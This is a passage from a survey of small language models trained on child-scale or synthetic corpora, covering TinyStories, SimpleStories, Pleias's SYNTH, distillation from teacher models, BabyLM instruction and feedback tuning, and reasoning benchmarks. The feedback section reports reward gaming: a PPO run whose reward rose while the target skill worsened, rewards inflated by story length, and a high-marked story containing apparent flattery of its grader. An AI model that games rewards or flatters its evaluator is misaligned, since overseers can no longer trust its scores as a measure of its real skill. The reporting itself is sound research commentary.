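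### Following instructions, as long as they ask for a story

In a second version of the corpus, TinyStories-Instruct, a random selection of instructions comes before each story. There are four types:

- words that the story must contain
- a sentence that must appear in it
- features, such as dialogue or a bad ending
- a summary of the plot in one or two lines

Eldan and Li produced these instructions mostly from finished stories. They reused the words and features from the original requests, picked a sentence at random from each story, and had GPT-3.5 write the summary. They then trained their model on each set of instructions followed by its story, as one continuous text, so it learned to predict stories that fit the instructions.

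GPT-4 graded how well the models followed 50 new sets of instructions. The average score rose from 4.3 out of ten for the 1-million-parameter model to 6.9 at 2.5 million and 8.4 at 33 million. GPT-4 scored 9.3. Depth mattered more for following instructions than for the plot. A wide model with one layer scored 6.1, and adding a second layer raised this to 8.0. This is probably because the model has to retrieve words from the top of the text, and a single standard layer cannot form an induction head.

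GPT-4's marks seem generous. In one test, the models had to write a story about a fish who finds a shiny rock, using the words "dive", "job" and "sorry". The two smallest models used none of the three words, yet GPT-4 gave them 6 and 7 out of 10 for consistency with the instructions. The 28-million-parameter model used all three and got a 9. A simple program that searched for the required words would have graded this part of the task more strictly.

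To test unseen combinations of instructions, Eldan and Li removed every training example that had both a word list and a summary, then gave a 33-million-parameter model both at once. In the example they print, the model used all three words ("come", "road" and "sad") and followed most of a summary about a bus that envies a shiny car, but left out the operation that was supposed to make the bus faster. This is some evidence that the model learned the instruction types separately and can combine them, but a single example shows little about how reliably it can do so.

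Following the instructions in this corpus is a much narrower skill than following instructions in general, because every instruction sets a condition on a children's story and every response is such a story. The training text contains no requests to shorten an email or explain a bill, so a model would most likely respond to one with another children's story. The models are therefore useful only at the lowest level, fluency within a narrow domain. Eldan and Li suggest that a company could similarly train a customer-service chatbot on a large set of invented calls. The chatbot would be useful for that one task, but its developer would have to anticipate nearly everything a customer might ask.

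### SimpleStories and other successors

Finke and colleagues found that 59% of TinyStories contain the words "once upon a time" and 17% contain "a little girl named". The corpus also has duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic descriptions of violence. The violence matters for safety because Eldan and Li had asked for stories in a three-year-old's vocabulary, and limiting a story's words does little to limit what happens in it. The corpus has two million stories, too many for anyone to read and check.

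Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each request specifies a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, such as a flashback. It often also specifies the story's first letter and the part of speech of its first word, so that the stories differ from the start. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of them. The researchers found no violent stories, which they attribute to better safety training of the model that wrote them. They included themes such as deception, scheming and betrayal so that other researchers can study how small models represent them.

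At about 225 words a story, the English half comes to roughly 450 million words, which is even further above child scale than TinyStories.

The five models trained on SimpleStories have 1.25 to 35 million parameters. GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the SimpleStories corpus, rated the largest well above TinyStories-33M for originality, coherence and overall quality, and slightly above it for grammar. Much of the advantage came from the tokenizer. Replacing GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with one of 4,096, built for these stories, raised the coherence score by 27 points out of 100. Nobody trained a model on TinyStories with an equally suitable tokenizer, so the comparison does not show how much the better stories helped.

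Two projects apply the idea to other languages. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) trains compact Romanian models from scratch on short synthetic moral tales and then uses them to generate more text. Halder and Mukherjee (2026), in *Multilingual TinyStories*, offer 132,942 stories in 17 Indian languages. Sarvam-M wrote the stories in seven of the languages, and Google Translate translated the Gujarati stories into the other ten. The corpus has 93.9 million tokens, with no more than 10 million in any language, so it really is child-scale. Halder and Mukherjee mention encouraging preliminary experiments but report no scores.

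### Textbooks and encyclopedia exercises

Eldan and Li also worked on phi, Microsoft's series of small models, which extends the approach from stories to textbooks. Phi-1.5 (2023) had 1.3 billion parameters and trained mainly on synthetic textbooks. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models. However, textbooks that a model writes to a single pattern end up too similar, and later phi models went back to including selected web pages. The more recent Phi-4-mini trained on about 5 trillion tokens, so the series is no longer an example of small-corpus training.

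Pleias tried again with SYNTH, a corpus of exercises that it released in November 2025. The starting material was 58,698 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the site's editors consider especially important, plus some on law, medicine and chemistry. The passages that Pleias used from them contain about 80 million tokens, or perhaps 60 million words, which is within child scale. To turn a passage into exercises, the system works in four steps:

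1. A program draws random requirements for a question, including its type, difficulty and language, and what kind of person is asking.
2. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this purpose, writes the question. It does this about 100 times for each passage.
3. Another fine-tuned model reads the question, the passage and a closely related passage. It writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, as if it had to work the answer out from memory.
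4. The new model trains on the question, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the passage.

A fifth of the exercises contain questions that are absurd, ambiguous or impossible to answer, and the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. Other parts of SYNTH cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied documents. According to AlphaNeural, a website that carries the dataset's description, SYNTH contains over 41 billion words (about 75 billion tokens), which is more than 400 times a childhood exposure of 100 million words.

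The models trained on much of their text more than once. Monad, the smallest, has 56 million parameters and trained on about 180 billion tokens. Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, trained on about 200 billion. Counting repeats, both trained on more than a hundred times as much text as the BabyLM Challenge allows. A larger Baguettotron from 2026, with 594 million parameters, trained on 158 billion tokens.

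### Scores on knowledge, mathematics and instructions

*SYNTH* (Pleias, 2025) describes Baguettotron as the best model of its size on three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and HotPotQA, a test of information retrieval. The ranking is against weak competitors and doesn't show how many problems Baguettotron solves. Monad did better than chance on the same tests, and its documentation page, *Monad* (Pleias, 2025), calls its MMLU result significantly beyond chance. That is remarkable for a model with less than half as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2.

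The 2026 paper is more informative because it includes a controlled comparison. Its researchers trained the 594-million-parameter design on three different corpora for the same number of steps. The two models without SYNTH could not give valid multiple-choice answers at first, so they received extra training on conversations and exam questions. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

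| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 tests with open answers |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| English Wikipedia, plus extra training | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDF documents, plus extra training | 25.1 | 13.5 |

Guessing gives about 25% on the multiple-choice tests, so only the SYNTH model had learned much that these tests could detect. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size but was trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens, scored 4.7 points higher on the multiple-choice tests and only 0.7 points higher on the others.

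SYNTH probably looks somewhat better on these tests than it would in everyday use. Its makers designed it with exams in mind, including multiple-choice exercises and adding the specialist articles to fill gaps revealed by earlier test results. The arithmetic exercises are variations on about 3,000 problems, so they give good practice in school mathematics but don't cover mathematics broadly. The models fell well behind on tests that depend on wider knowledge, such as GeoBench. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 594-million-parameter model got 1.9% right.

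For factual accuracy, the researchers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects from SYNTH's own source articles. Another model then split the answers into single statements and checked them against the source text:

| Model | Training tokens | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (56 million parameters) | 180 billion | 16% | 22% |
| Baguettotron (321 million) | 200 billion | 32% | 17% |
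| Baguettotron (594 million) | 158 billion | 42% | 11% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 31% | 16% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 5 trillion | 27% | 8% |

The source text neither supported nor contradicted the remaining statements. This way of scoring favours the SYNTH models, because a true statement that Phi-4-mini learned elsewhere gets no credit if the source doesn't mention it. If we count only statements that the source confirms or contradicts, the larger Baguettotron is right 79% of the time and Phi-4-mini 77%. This is effectively a tie, which is still impressive because Phi-4-mini is six times as large. Monad made more false statements than true ones.

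The SYNTH models follow instructions without a separate stage of instruction tuning, because their whole training corpus consists of requests and responses. Like TinyStories-Instruct models, they learn the kinds of request in their corpus, but the range is far wider. The larger Baguettotron could not operate other software until it had trained on another 1.5 billion tokens that included examples of doing so. It then scored 53% on a standard test, against 49% for a specialised Google model with 270 million parameters. Separately, further training on synthetic telecommunications exercises raised its score on questions in that field from 42% to 57%. These are good results for the second level of usefulness, adaptation to one narrow task, but they do not show that the models would work as general assistants. SYNTH contains no computer code, and Pleias concedes that fully synthetic training will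 not, for now, produce a "gpt-5 at home".

Some models are trained on other data as well as SYNTH. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small model trained first on about 350 billion tokens of educational web pages to gain general knowledge, then on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH to learn how to reason and answer.

### How much of this comes from the teacher

The main objection to calling any of these models data-efficient is that the models that wrote their training text learned from far more data. Wu and Papyan note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on orders of magnitude more tokens than TinyStories contains. One of the models that wrote SYNTH's arithmetic exercises belongs to the Qwen3 family, whose 36 trillion training tokens equal about 270,000 childhoods' worth of language. A model trained on these models' writing could benefit from all that text in condensed form.

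A standard identity shows why training on a teacher's text is a form of distillation. If a teacher T writes the corpus and a student S learns to predict it, the student's average surprisal is

L = H(T) + D(T‖S)

H(T) is the unpredictability of the teacher's writing, which the student cannot change. D(T‖S) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only if the two are identical. Training can therefore lower the loss only by making the student more like its teacher, at least on the kind of text the prompts elicit. When people write the corpus, the same formula applies, with T standing for those people.

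What a student model learns from its teacher depends on the prompts used to generate the training text. A model trained on TinyStories learns very few facts, since the stories seldom contain any beyond common knowledge, but it learns its teachers' clean grammar, orderly plots and sense of what usually follows from what. A transcript of a real kitchen conversation offers much less of this per word. GPT-2 trained on the GPT-4 dialogues in TinyDialogues did no better on grammar than GPT-2 trained on real caregivers' speech, but it did much better on word meanings.

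The comparison of corpora helps to separate the effect of facts from that of skills in SYNTH. The Wikipedia model was trained on about 17 passes through the English encyclopedia, which includes nearly all of SYNTH's source articles, yet it scored close to chance. Since the facts were available to both models, most of SYNTH's advantage must come from the questions, worked reasoning and varied phrasings of the same point that the teachers added. Some of the advantage may also come from repetition, because SYNTH covers each of its passages far more often.

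The other experiment tested whether teachers also pass on facts that are not in the source articles. The researchers asked their largest model about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the source set. This model has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion at a time. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects inside the set. When it did answer, the share of checkable statements that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a comparable model trained on web text, declined 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%. The refusals alone could reflect caution that SYNTH teaches, but the drop in accuracy suggests that the model knew less about the outside subjects. If so, the teachers passed on their skills widely but few facts from outside the source articles, and whoever chooses those articles largely decides what the model knows.

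"Trained only on child-scale data" can mean that the model itself read no more words than a child hears, or that the whole process of producing it used no more than that. TinyStories and SYNTH are too large to meet even the first condition. A synthetic corpus of 100 million words would meet it, and the BabyLM rules accept one, but no corpus written by a commercial language model meets the second. The computing required is also easy to understate. The Pleias team used more than twice as much computing time to generate text as to train models. Its published total leaves out the 81,264 requests it sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for examples and all the computing Google used to train Gemini and Gemma.

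Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, raised a related point about an earlier Pleias corpus, which the company presented as free of copyright problems (Willison, 2024). The corpus included over 30 billion synthetic words, and he remarked that this could be "a form of copyright laundering" if the models that generated them had trained on unlicensed text. In both cases, a description of the final corpus leaves out the material used to produce it.

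Defenders of synthetic corpora point out that most of them never claimed to imitate a child. Their arguments are sound, but they support different claims. Eldan and Li wanted to know how small a model can be and still write coherent English, and for that question it doesn't matter who wrote the stories. Pleias wants cheap models whose knowledge it can trace to a source, and it argues that its system of small specialised models, search and automatic checks produces better text than any of its parts could alone.

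Children have teachers too. A parent who simplifies a story for a toddler draws on decades of experience that nobody counts towards the toddler's 100 million words, so using a teacher is arguably not cheating in itself. GPT-4 differs from a parent in scale, since a parent has heard and read perhaps a few childhoods' worth of language and GPT-4 was trained on many thousands.

Synthetic text can help even when it adds no outside knowledge. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, models improved when trained on text from teacher models that had been trained on only the same 200 million tokens. Some of the benefit of synthetic text must therefore come from its form. To find out how much, researchers could train a teacher on 100 million words, have it write stories or exercises, and compare a student trained on that text with a student trained on text from GPT-4. The GPT-4 student's lead would directly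 measure what the trillions of extra tokens in GPT-4's training contributed.

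## Instruction tuning, dialogue training and teacher feedback

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked two child-scale models what they like to do in summer. BabyLlama, a 2023 BabyLM entry, repeated the question and continued, "The months are hotter and colder. So, the months are longer and". The other model, which the team had trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, replied "What's the matter?" and then "Nothing", followed by similar lines. A fifth of that corpus is film subtitles, in which one question often follows another, so the reply is a plausible next line of film dialogue even though it is useless as an answer.

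Developers of large models solve this problem with a second stage of training, which uses either examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning) or feedback on answers the model has written. Pleias managed without this stage, but only with a corpus far above child scale. Several BabyLM teams have tried to get a model to answer requests after training on no more than 100 million words.

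### Instruction tuning on a child's word budget

Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, pretrained two models, with 100 million and 140 million parameters, on about 91 million words of the BabyLM corpus. They then tuned both models on two sets of examples. The conversational set had 38,802 pairs of a remark and its reply from the Switchboard telephone calls. For the question-answering set, they used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to generate questions and answers from Simple English Wikipedia articles, with three questions per article. The answers had to be at least two or three sentences long and easy for a young person to understand. Only the replies counted towards the loss during tuning, so the models learned to produce answers and not questions.

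Some versions trained on both sets shuffled together (merged), and others on one set after the other (sequential), in either order. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on GLUE tasks, on each task at least one instruction-tuned version did better than the model without instruction tuning. The differences were small, and no version was best on every task. Some of this is probably luck, because there were five instruction-tuned versions for each untuned model, and if all six were equally good, the untuned one would come top on only about one task in six. The sequential versions were the most consistent, scoring above average on every task. Versions trained on only one of the two sets did no better than the untuned model.

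Instruction tuning did not consistently improve results on the zero-shot tests, even though the tuned models had processed more text. Capone and colleagues suggest that at this scale, tuning adapts a model to one kind of exchange and weakens its general grasp of language. CLASS-IT won the 2025 human-likeness prize in the Strict track, but this is weak evidence for instruction tuning, because the smaller models predicted people's reading times better than the larger ones. Among the smaller models, the one without instruction tuning did slightly better.

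Capone and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures conversation. The experiment shows that instruction tuning makes a child-scale model slightly easier to adapt to a narrow task, but it does not show whether the model can answer a question.

### Pretraining on dialogue alone

Another option is to pretrain the model on conversation. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation from CHILDES. They split the transcripts into groups of three consecutive turns and kept the speaker labels, so that the model could learn how each turn depends on the one before.

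They also built a test of dialogue continuation. Each item has a caregiver's remark, the child's real reply and a random reply of the same length from another conversation. For example, after "pull the string", the real reply was "and where do they hook it?" and the random one was "do you know what it was?" The researchers left out replies that repeated the caregiver's words, because a model could pick those out just by matching words.

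The model preferred the real reply 64% of the time. The organisers' baseline for the interaction track, which was trained on ten times as much text, scored 58%. A perfect score is probably impossible, since children often change the subject. In one example, the real reply to "I think they just throw it on the side" was "you know what Mom?", which could follow almost anything.

The model did badly on standard tests. It scored 56% on BLiMP, not far above chance. After fine-tuning, it and all six later versions described below scored 64.04% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The seven models also scored identically on two other tasks, so they had probably learned to give the same answer every time.

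To make the replies more fitting, Padovani and colleagues tried two methods of learning from preferences. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes replies, a separate program scores them, and training raises the probability of the words in replies that score better than expected. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, PPO limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

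Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, without the scoring program. Training makes the better reply more probable, relative to the worse one, than it was under the original model.

For DPO, the preferred reply was either what a real child had said or what Llama wrote when asked to answer like a child. For PPO, the team tried four scores: the number of words the reply shared with Llama's reply, its similarity in meaning to Llama's reply, a rating from 0 to 5 by another model, OLMo, and the probability Llama assigned to the reply.

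| Version | Prefers the real reply | Zorro (simple grammar) | BLiMP (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue pretraining only | 64.3% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| DPO, real children's replies | 68.4% | 64.8% | 55.6% |
| DPO, Llama's replies | 64.9% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| PPO, shared words | 62.0% | 62.5% | 55.1% |
| PPO, similar meaning | 61.1% | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| PPO, marks from OLMo | 60.6% | 65.2% | 55.3% |
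| PPO, probability according to Llama | 63.7% | 63.7% | 55.1% |
| Interaction baseline (100 million words) | 58.1% | 77.7% | 72.2% |

DPO looks better than PPO here, but the comparison is not quite fair because DPO with real replies trains the model on exactly what the dialogue test measures. With Llama's replies, DPO gained only 0.6 points, so the source of the replies seems to matter more than the method. Llama's imitations of a child are fluent but evidently not much like what children say. PPO training was also unstable, and the team did not search for better settings, so more careful tuning might improve its results.

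In one PPO run, the reward rose without any improvement in the skill it was meant to encourage. At first, Llama assigned the model's replies a higher probability than about six of ten replies that Llama itself generated. By the end, this had risen to about eight of ten, but the model had become slightly worse at recognising real replies. Longer replies almost always have a lower total probability, so this reward may favour short, bland ones.

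### A teacher that corrects and a teacher that grades

The 2025 BabyLM Challenge had a separate interaction track, in which a student model learned from a teacher model. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the teacher could be a Llama model with up to 8 billion parameters or any language model with fewer than 1 billion, and teams could fine-tune it without limit. The teacher could provide text or scores, but the student had no access to the teacher's internal probabilities. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and generate at most 100 million of its own.

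In the organisers' baseline, a Llama teacher corrects the writing of a GPT-2 student. The student gets the first 256 tokens of a passage from the corpus and writes a continuation, which Llama revises for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student first trains on the corrected passages in the ordinary way. It then trains with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, to prefer the corrected version to its own. The process repeats for 20 rounds, each with a new part of the corpus.

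Correction did not help on the contest's language tasks. The baseline, which had a teacher, averaged 54.1, while the same GPT-2 design without one averaged 55.4. The corrections may have been too extensive to learn from, since a passage that Llama has largely rewritten doesn't show the student which of its own words were wrong.

The winning system used a teacher that only gives marks. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, pretrained a GPT-2 model with ten passes through 90 million words. They then had it continue the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times. Llama marked every story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and PPO trained the model to earn a higher reward:

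R = [(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 9 + 0.4 · L / 100] / 1.4

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three marks, and L is the length of the story. The researchers also penalized the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version.

The model's stories got longer and received higher marks, while most of its other scores hardly changed. BLiMP stayed at 77.5%, Entity Tracking rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, and GLUE fell by 0.7 points. Mayer Martins and colleagues argue that Entity Tracking improved because the model had practised keeping track of characters and objects. This is possible, but in the experiments by Padovani and colleagues, scores on this test ranged from 16% to 36% depending on the reward.

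Their main claim is that one million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of further pretraining. A version pretrained on only 90 million words earned an average of 2.3 marks after the interaction, more than a version that had processed 500 million words but had no interaction. The claim needs several qualifications:

- The maximum was evidently 9 marks, so 2.3 is still a very low score.
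- Llama's marks were also the training target, so they overstate any improvement that a human reader would notice.
- The 410 million extra words were repeats of the same 90 million.
- The "one million words" are apparently Llama's marks, three for each story. The model also wrote about 20 million words of its own, and this stage took 20 hours on a graphics processor, compared with less than 10 for pretraining.

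The stories themselves are the best evidence of what the model can do. One from the middle of the run begins "there lived an unquenchable king. But cannot the words wear off" and goes on to mention a bird-cage and "fish-skin preservation". It got one mark out of nine but a reward of 0.26, more than two thirds of it for length. The highest-scoring story, with eight marks, contains the words "you have told us a great story". The model more likely produced this apparent flattery of the marker by chance than learned it, because the story came early in the run, at number 8,821 of 331,200. Llama gave it nearly full marks even though it has no plot. Eldan and Li's models wrote far more coherent stories with a quarter of the parameters, but they were trained on a much larger corpus of tidy synthetic stories.

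The organisers merged the interaction track into the main ones in 2026, partly because, as Gul and colleagues state, no interaction entry had outperformed the models in the Strict track. The interaction winner's average on the language tasks was 4 points below the best Strict entry's and also below the plain GPT-2's. If human-likeness counts equally, the winner scored 37.6, slightly above both Strict prize-winners but below the best GPT-BERT baseline, at 43.5. Their claim is therefore fair as a comparison of the best models. But the contest's tests do not measure the quality of stories or replies, so they would miss much of what a teacher might improve.

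Earlier attempts had similar results. *BabyStories* (2023) tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on human judgements of stories. According to Padovani and colleagues, this made the models easier to fine-tune but did not help on zero-shot tests. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi, who rewarded a model for remarks that a parent would not need to query. The model produced fewer ungrammatical remarks, but its scores on grammar tests barely changed. Feedback at this scale seems to improve mainly the behaviour it rewards.

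The clearest gain from a larger model in 2026 came from using it to rewrite training text. Qwenfant trained on the rewritten text and received no feedback on its own writing.

### Conversations of several turns

Salhan and colleagues tried to improve whole conversations with a system called ContingentChat. Researchers on child language call replies contingent when they are prompt, direct and meaningful. The student model has 125 million parameters and uses the design of OPT, which Meta released in 2022. It reads two turns of a Switchboard call and writes the next one. Llama then writes a better version, and the student is trained to prefer it. The team compared two methods related to DPO for this step. CPO kept the student close to Llama's wording, while ORPO gave it more freedom.

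Training reportedly made the replies more grammatical and cohesive, with the best results from CPO. The cohesion score, which combines several measures such as variety of vocabulary and consistency of tense, was 0.50 for the best CPO model and 0.43 for a basic OPT model. The two models were pretrained differently, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

The appendix also gives scores for what seems to be the same student before tuning, and this comparison is much less favourable to tuning. In four-turn conversations with replies of up to 50 tokens, the tuned student scored 0.54 and the untuned one 0.50. With replies of up to 250 tokens, the tuned student scored 0.48 and the untuned one 0.52.

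People also judged ten conversations of eight turns each. The better students passed on grammar and cohesion but failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. Llama's turns failed on the same four points. Perhaps a conversation can't stay coherent for long when one side's replies don't address what the other said, or perhaps the standard was too strict to tell good replies from bad ones. In either case, the students' replies were not good enough for an assistant. Gul and colleagues mention some toxic replies as a further obstacle.

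In a second experiment, the teacher moved from simple replies to advanced ones, or the reverse. The students ended with almost identical BLiMP scores, 75.2% and 75.3%, and the team found only limited gains in conversation. This fits the weak results of curricula in pretraining.

### Too little text, too few parameters or the wrong examples

These failures may have occurred because the models were trained on too little text to understand a request, because they are too small, or because the tuning examples taught them the wrong thing.

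The best evidence on the amount of text comes from Mayer Martins and colleagues, who started the same interaction from copies of one model that had processed different amounts of text. The copy with 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but its marks stayed close to zero. With 50 million words or more, the marks improved. PPO has little to reinforce if a model almost never writes a good story, so feedback probably cannot work below some minimum amount of text. Consistent with this, Salhan and colleagues saw unstable results in preliminary trials with models trained on fewer than 100 million words.

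Passing this minimum is not enough, since even the copy with the most pretraining wrote about the unquenchable king. The experiment also cannot show what more new text would do, because training beyond 90 million words only repeated the same corpus.

The effect of parameter count is harder to judge. Capone and colleagues' larger model did better on GLUE, but it also had fewer layers and a bigger vocabulary, and the difference between 100 million and 140 million parameters is too small to show much about the effect of size. The TinyStories-Instruct models with 33 million parameters followed simple requests for stories, so small size alone does not prevent a model from following instructions, though it may limit the range of instructions the model can follow.

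The two DPO versions come closest to a controlled comparison of tuning examples. Real replies helped much more than Llama's, but the team matched the lengths of the two replies in each pair only in the version with real replies. The choice of pretraining text can also cause problems. When Salhan and colleagues added 50 million words of informational writing for children, mostly news, their models could not produce a conversation.

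The effects of poor training settings can look like any of these problems. Salhan and colleagues trained student models with the same corpus and architecture, but used passages of 4,096 tokens for some and 1,024 for the others. The models trained on the longer passages scored about 56% on BLiMP, compared with 75% or more for the others, and failed all six human criteria.

A better experiment would hold the tuning examples fixed and vary the other factors one at a time. Meta's original 125-million-parameter OPT model would be a good starting point, because it has the same design as the ContingentChat student but was pretrained on far more text. Researchers could tune both models on the same examples and have people judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the original did much better, the student's problem would be its pretraining text. If both failed, researchers could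 try larger OPT models to test whether size was the cause, and different examples to test whether the tuning was.

I can't be confident without that test, but the existing evidence points mainly to the text. Tuning examples can show a model what an answer looks like, but neither a few million words of them nor worked examples in a prompt can supply the broad knowledge a general assistant needs.

### Tuning data is training data

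Instruction data also counts toward the 100-million-word limit, so Capone and colleagues had 8.7 million fewer words for pretraining because they included question-answering data. They suggest that a larger share of instruction data might work better.

As with other synthetic text, the word limit does not include the data used to train Llama, which generated the text. Yang and colleagues note that a final word count is not enough to document the use of external teachers in the 2026 contest.

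Marks convey much less of what a teacher knows than written answers do. In the storytelling experiment, each story's three marks added up to one of ten possible totals, from 0 to 9. All 331,200 totals together contain less than 140 kilobytes of information, while 8.7 million words of English take up roughly 50 megabytes.

A developer who chooses simple pretraining text to keep out dangerous knowledge has to check teacher-written answers just as carefully, because they can contain facts that the pretraining text does not. A teacher that only marks the model's answers can hardly add facts, but its marks can still encourage bad habits, such as writing long answers with little content.

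## Tests of reasoning, world knowledge and pragmatic understanding

A model can write a grammatical sentence without having learned anything about its subject. Several researchers have therefore given trained child-scale models tests in which the model only has to pick the right text over a wrong one. Most scores are much closer to chance than grammar scores are. But some of these tests are too small, or too easy to pass by guessing, to show exactly what the models lack.

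### Contest scores close to chance

Charpentier and colleagues report scores of about 50% to 54% on EWoK, the test of world knowledge, in the 2025 BabyLM contest. This is little or no better than guessing, which gives 50%. Scores in 2026 were similar. In the table below, the columns for 10 and 100 million words each cover four models from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, including the organisers' GPT-2 baseline. The middle column covers the ten leading Strict-Small entries that Yang and colleagues list.

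| Test | Chance | 10 million words | Leading entries, 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50% | 64–69% | 67–73% | 74–78% |
| EWoK (world knowledge) | 50% | 50–51% | 50–56% | 52–55% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 50% | 51–52% | 52–55% | 53–58% |
| Entity Tracking | 20% | 18–20% | 17–29% | 16–22% |

More text teaches the models a little about the world. From 10 to 100 million words of training text, the GPT-2 baseline gained 3.7 points on EWoK and 4.0 on COMPS, compared with 9.5 on BLiMP. EWoK scores also rose during training in the 2025 contest, but within a narrow range.

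Models with better grammar do not reliably score higher on tests of knowledge. Among the ten leading entries, the one with the highest EWoK score (56%) had almost the lowest BLiMP score. The entry with the best grammar scored highest on COMPS and lowest on Entity Tracking.

Fine-tuning helps with some kinds of inference. After fine-tuning, the best model trained on 100 million words in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* was right 63% of the time about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, compared with 36% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. But on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, six of the eight models scored exactly 63.46%, and the same kind of baseline scores 61.54%. These percentages fit a test of 52 questions, in which case each of the six models got one more question right than the baseline.

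Entity Tracking is the hardest of these tests to interpret. In the 2025 contest, scores in the Strict track started high, dropped and then rose again during training. A model that has barely begun training cannot be keeping track of boxes, so the early scores must come from some response bias that happens to suit the answer options. Some passages are also longer than the 128-token sequences on which Vaira and colleagues trained their models, so the start of the story can be cut off. Testing with 256 tokens did not change which corpus gave better results (Britannica, in most comparisons), but the risk of cutting off text is a reason to be careful with scores from models trained on short passages.

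Some evidence suggests that training can improve the entity-tracking skill itself. Yang and colleagues used a late training stage that hid more of the nearby clues from their contest model. In both runs, this raised the model's Entity Tracking score by about 1.3 points compared with ordinary continued training. The model still scored only 29%, which is far from reliable.

### Nineteen tasks from developmental psychology

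Unlike the contest tests, *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, January 2026) was designed around what young children can do. It turns 19 classic experiments with children into multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each experiment, and Dhole checked it by hand. GPT-5.2 then wrote ten variants of each question, which Dhole also reviewed. The test has 11 questions per experiment, or 209 in total.

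Dhole gave the test to the BabyLM organisers' GPT-2 baselines for 10 and 100 million words. These are the results for eight of the tasks, as the number of correct answers out of 11:

| Task | What the model has to work out | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cause and effect | Whether something can happen without a cause | 7 | 11 |
| Blicket detector | Which objects set off a machine, given several trials | 7 | 8 |
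| Transitive inference | How A compares with C, given A with B and B with C | 1 | 4 |
| Analogical problem solving | How the solution in one story applies to another | 0 | 4 |
| Simple counterfactual | What would have happened if the cause had been absent | 2 | 7 |
| Conservation of number | Whether accidentally moving objects changes how many there are | 11 | 6 |
| Pretend syllogism | What follows from a false premise, such as "All bears fly" | 7 | 1 |
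| Causal structure | Which of several things causes which | 9 | 2 |

Across all 19 tasks, the smaller-corpus model averaged 52.15% and the larger-corpus model 53.59%, a difference of three correct answers (109 versus 112).

The usual margin of error for a score p on n questions is

m = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for a score near 50% on 11 questions is 30 percentage points either way. A model that got 7 out of 11 could easily have a true success rate of 40% or 85%. For all 209 questions, the margin is about 7 points, so the difference between the two averages could be due to chance.

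Dhole concludes that more text helps with several causal and physical tasks, but the evidence is weak. Two scores on a single task have to differ by roughly 42 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and scores differ by that much on only four of the 19 tasks. The model trained on less text did better on three of those four. Even these differences may not mean much, because the 11 questions in a task are variants of one original. A response pattern that gives the right answer to one variant will probably give it to most of the others, so a single change in that pattern could reduce the number of correct answers from nine to two.

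Dhole does not give a chance level, so it is also unclear what score a model would get by guessing. If every question had two options, guessing would give about 105 correct answers, and neither model would be measurably better than that. With four options, guessing would give about 52, and both models would be far above it. The missing chance level may explain why the abstract calls performance "low" while the results section calls it "moderate to strong".

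The scoring method adds a bias towards short answers. Dhole takes the answer with the highest total log-probability, and every additional token lowers the total. If one answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, and another has five, each with a probability of 1 in 3, the totals are −4.2 and −5.5. The shorter answer is chosen even though the model gives every token of the longer one a higher probability. Dhole tried to keep the options similar in length but did not require it.

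The results are also weak evidence about child-directed speech. Dhole describes both models as trained on it, but it makes up only 29 million of the 100 million words in the larger corpus. Comparisons with children are equally loose, because most four-year-olds pass the best-known of these tasks using puppets, toys and real machines. Dhole acknowledges that written versions may be a poor substitute for some of these tasks.

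### Rules of cooperative conversation

If someone asks how you like your tea, "In a cup" is grammatical and probably true, but unhelpful. Pragmatics is the study of how people get from the literal meaning of words to what a speaker means in context. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people can do this because they expect each other to follow maxims, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information.

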